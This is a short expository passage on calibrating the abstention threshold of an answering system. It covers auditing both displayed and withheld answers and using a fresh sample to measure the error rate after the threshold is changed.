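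Audited answers can also serve as new calibration data, since their questions are closer to next week's than those in any benchmark. The operator should then also audit some of the answers that the system withheld, because only their labels can show that a more lenient threshold would be safe. Labels for displayed answers show what a stricter threshold would have removed. After changing the threshold, the operator needs a fresh sample to measure the new error rate, because the old sample influenced the choice of threshold.
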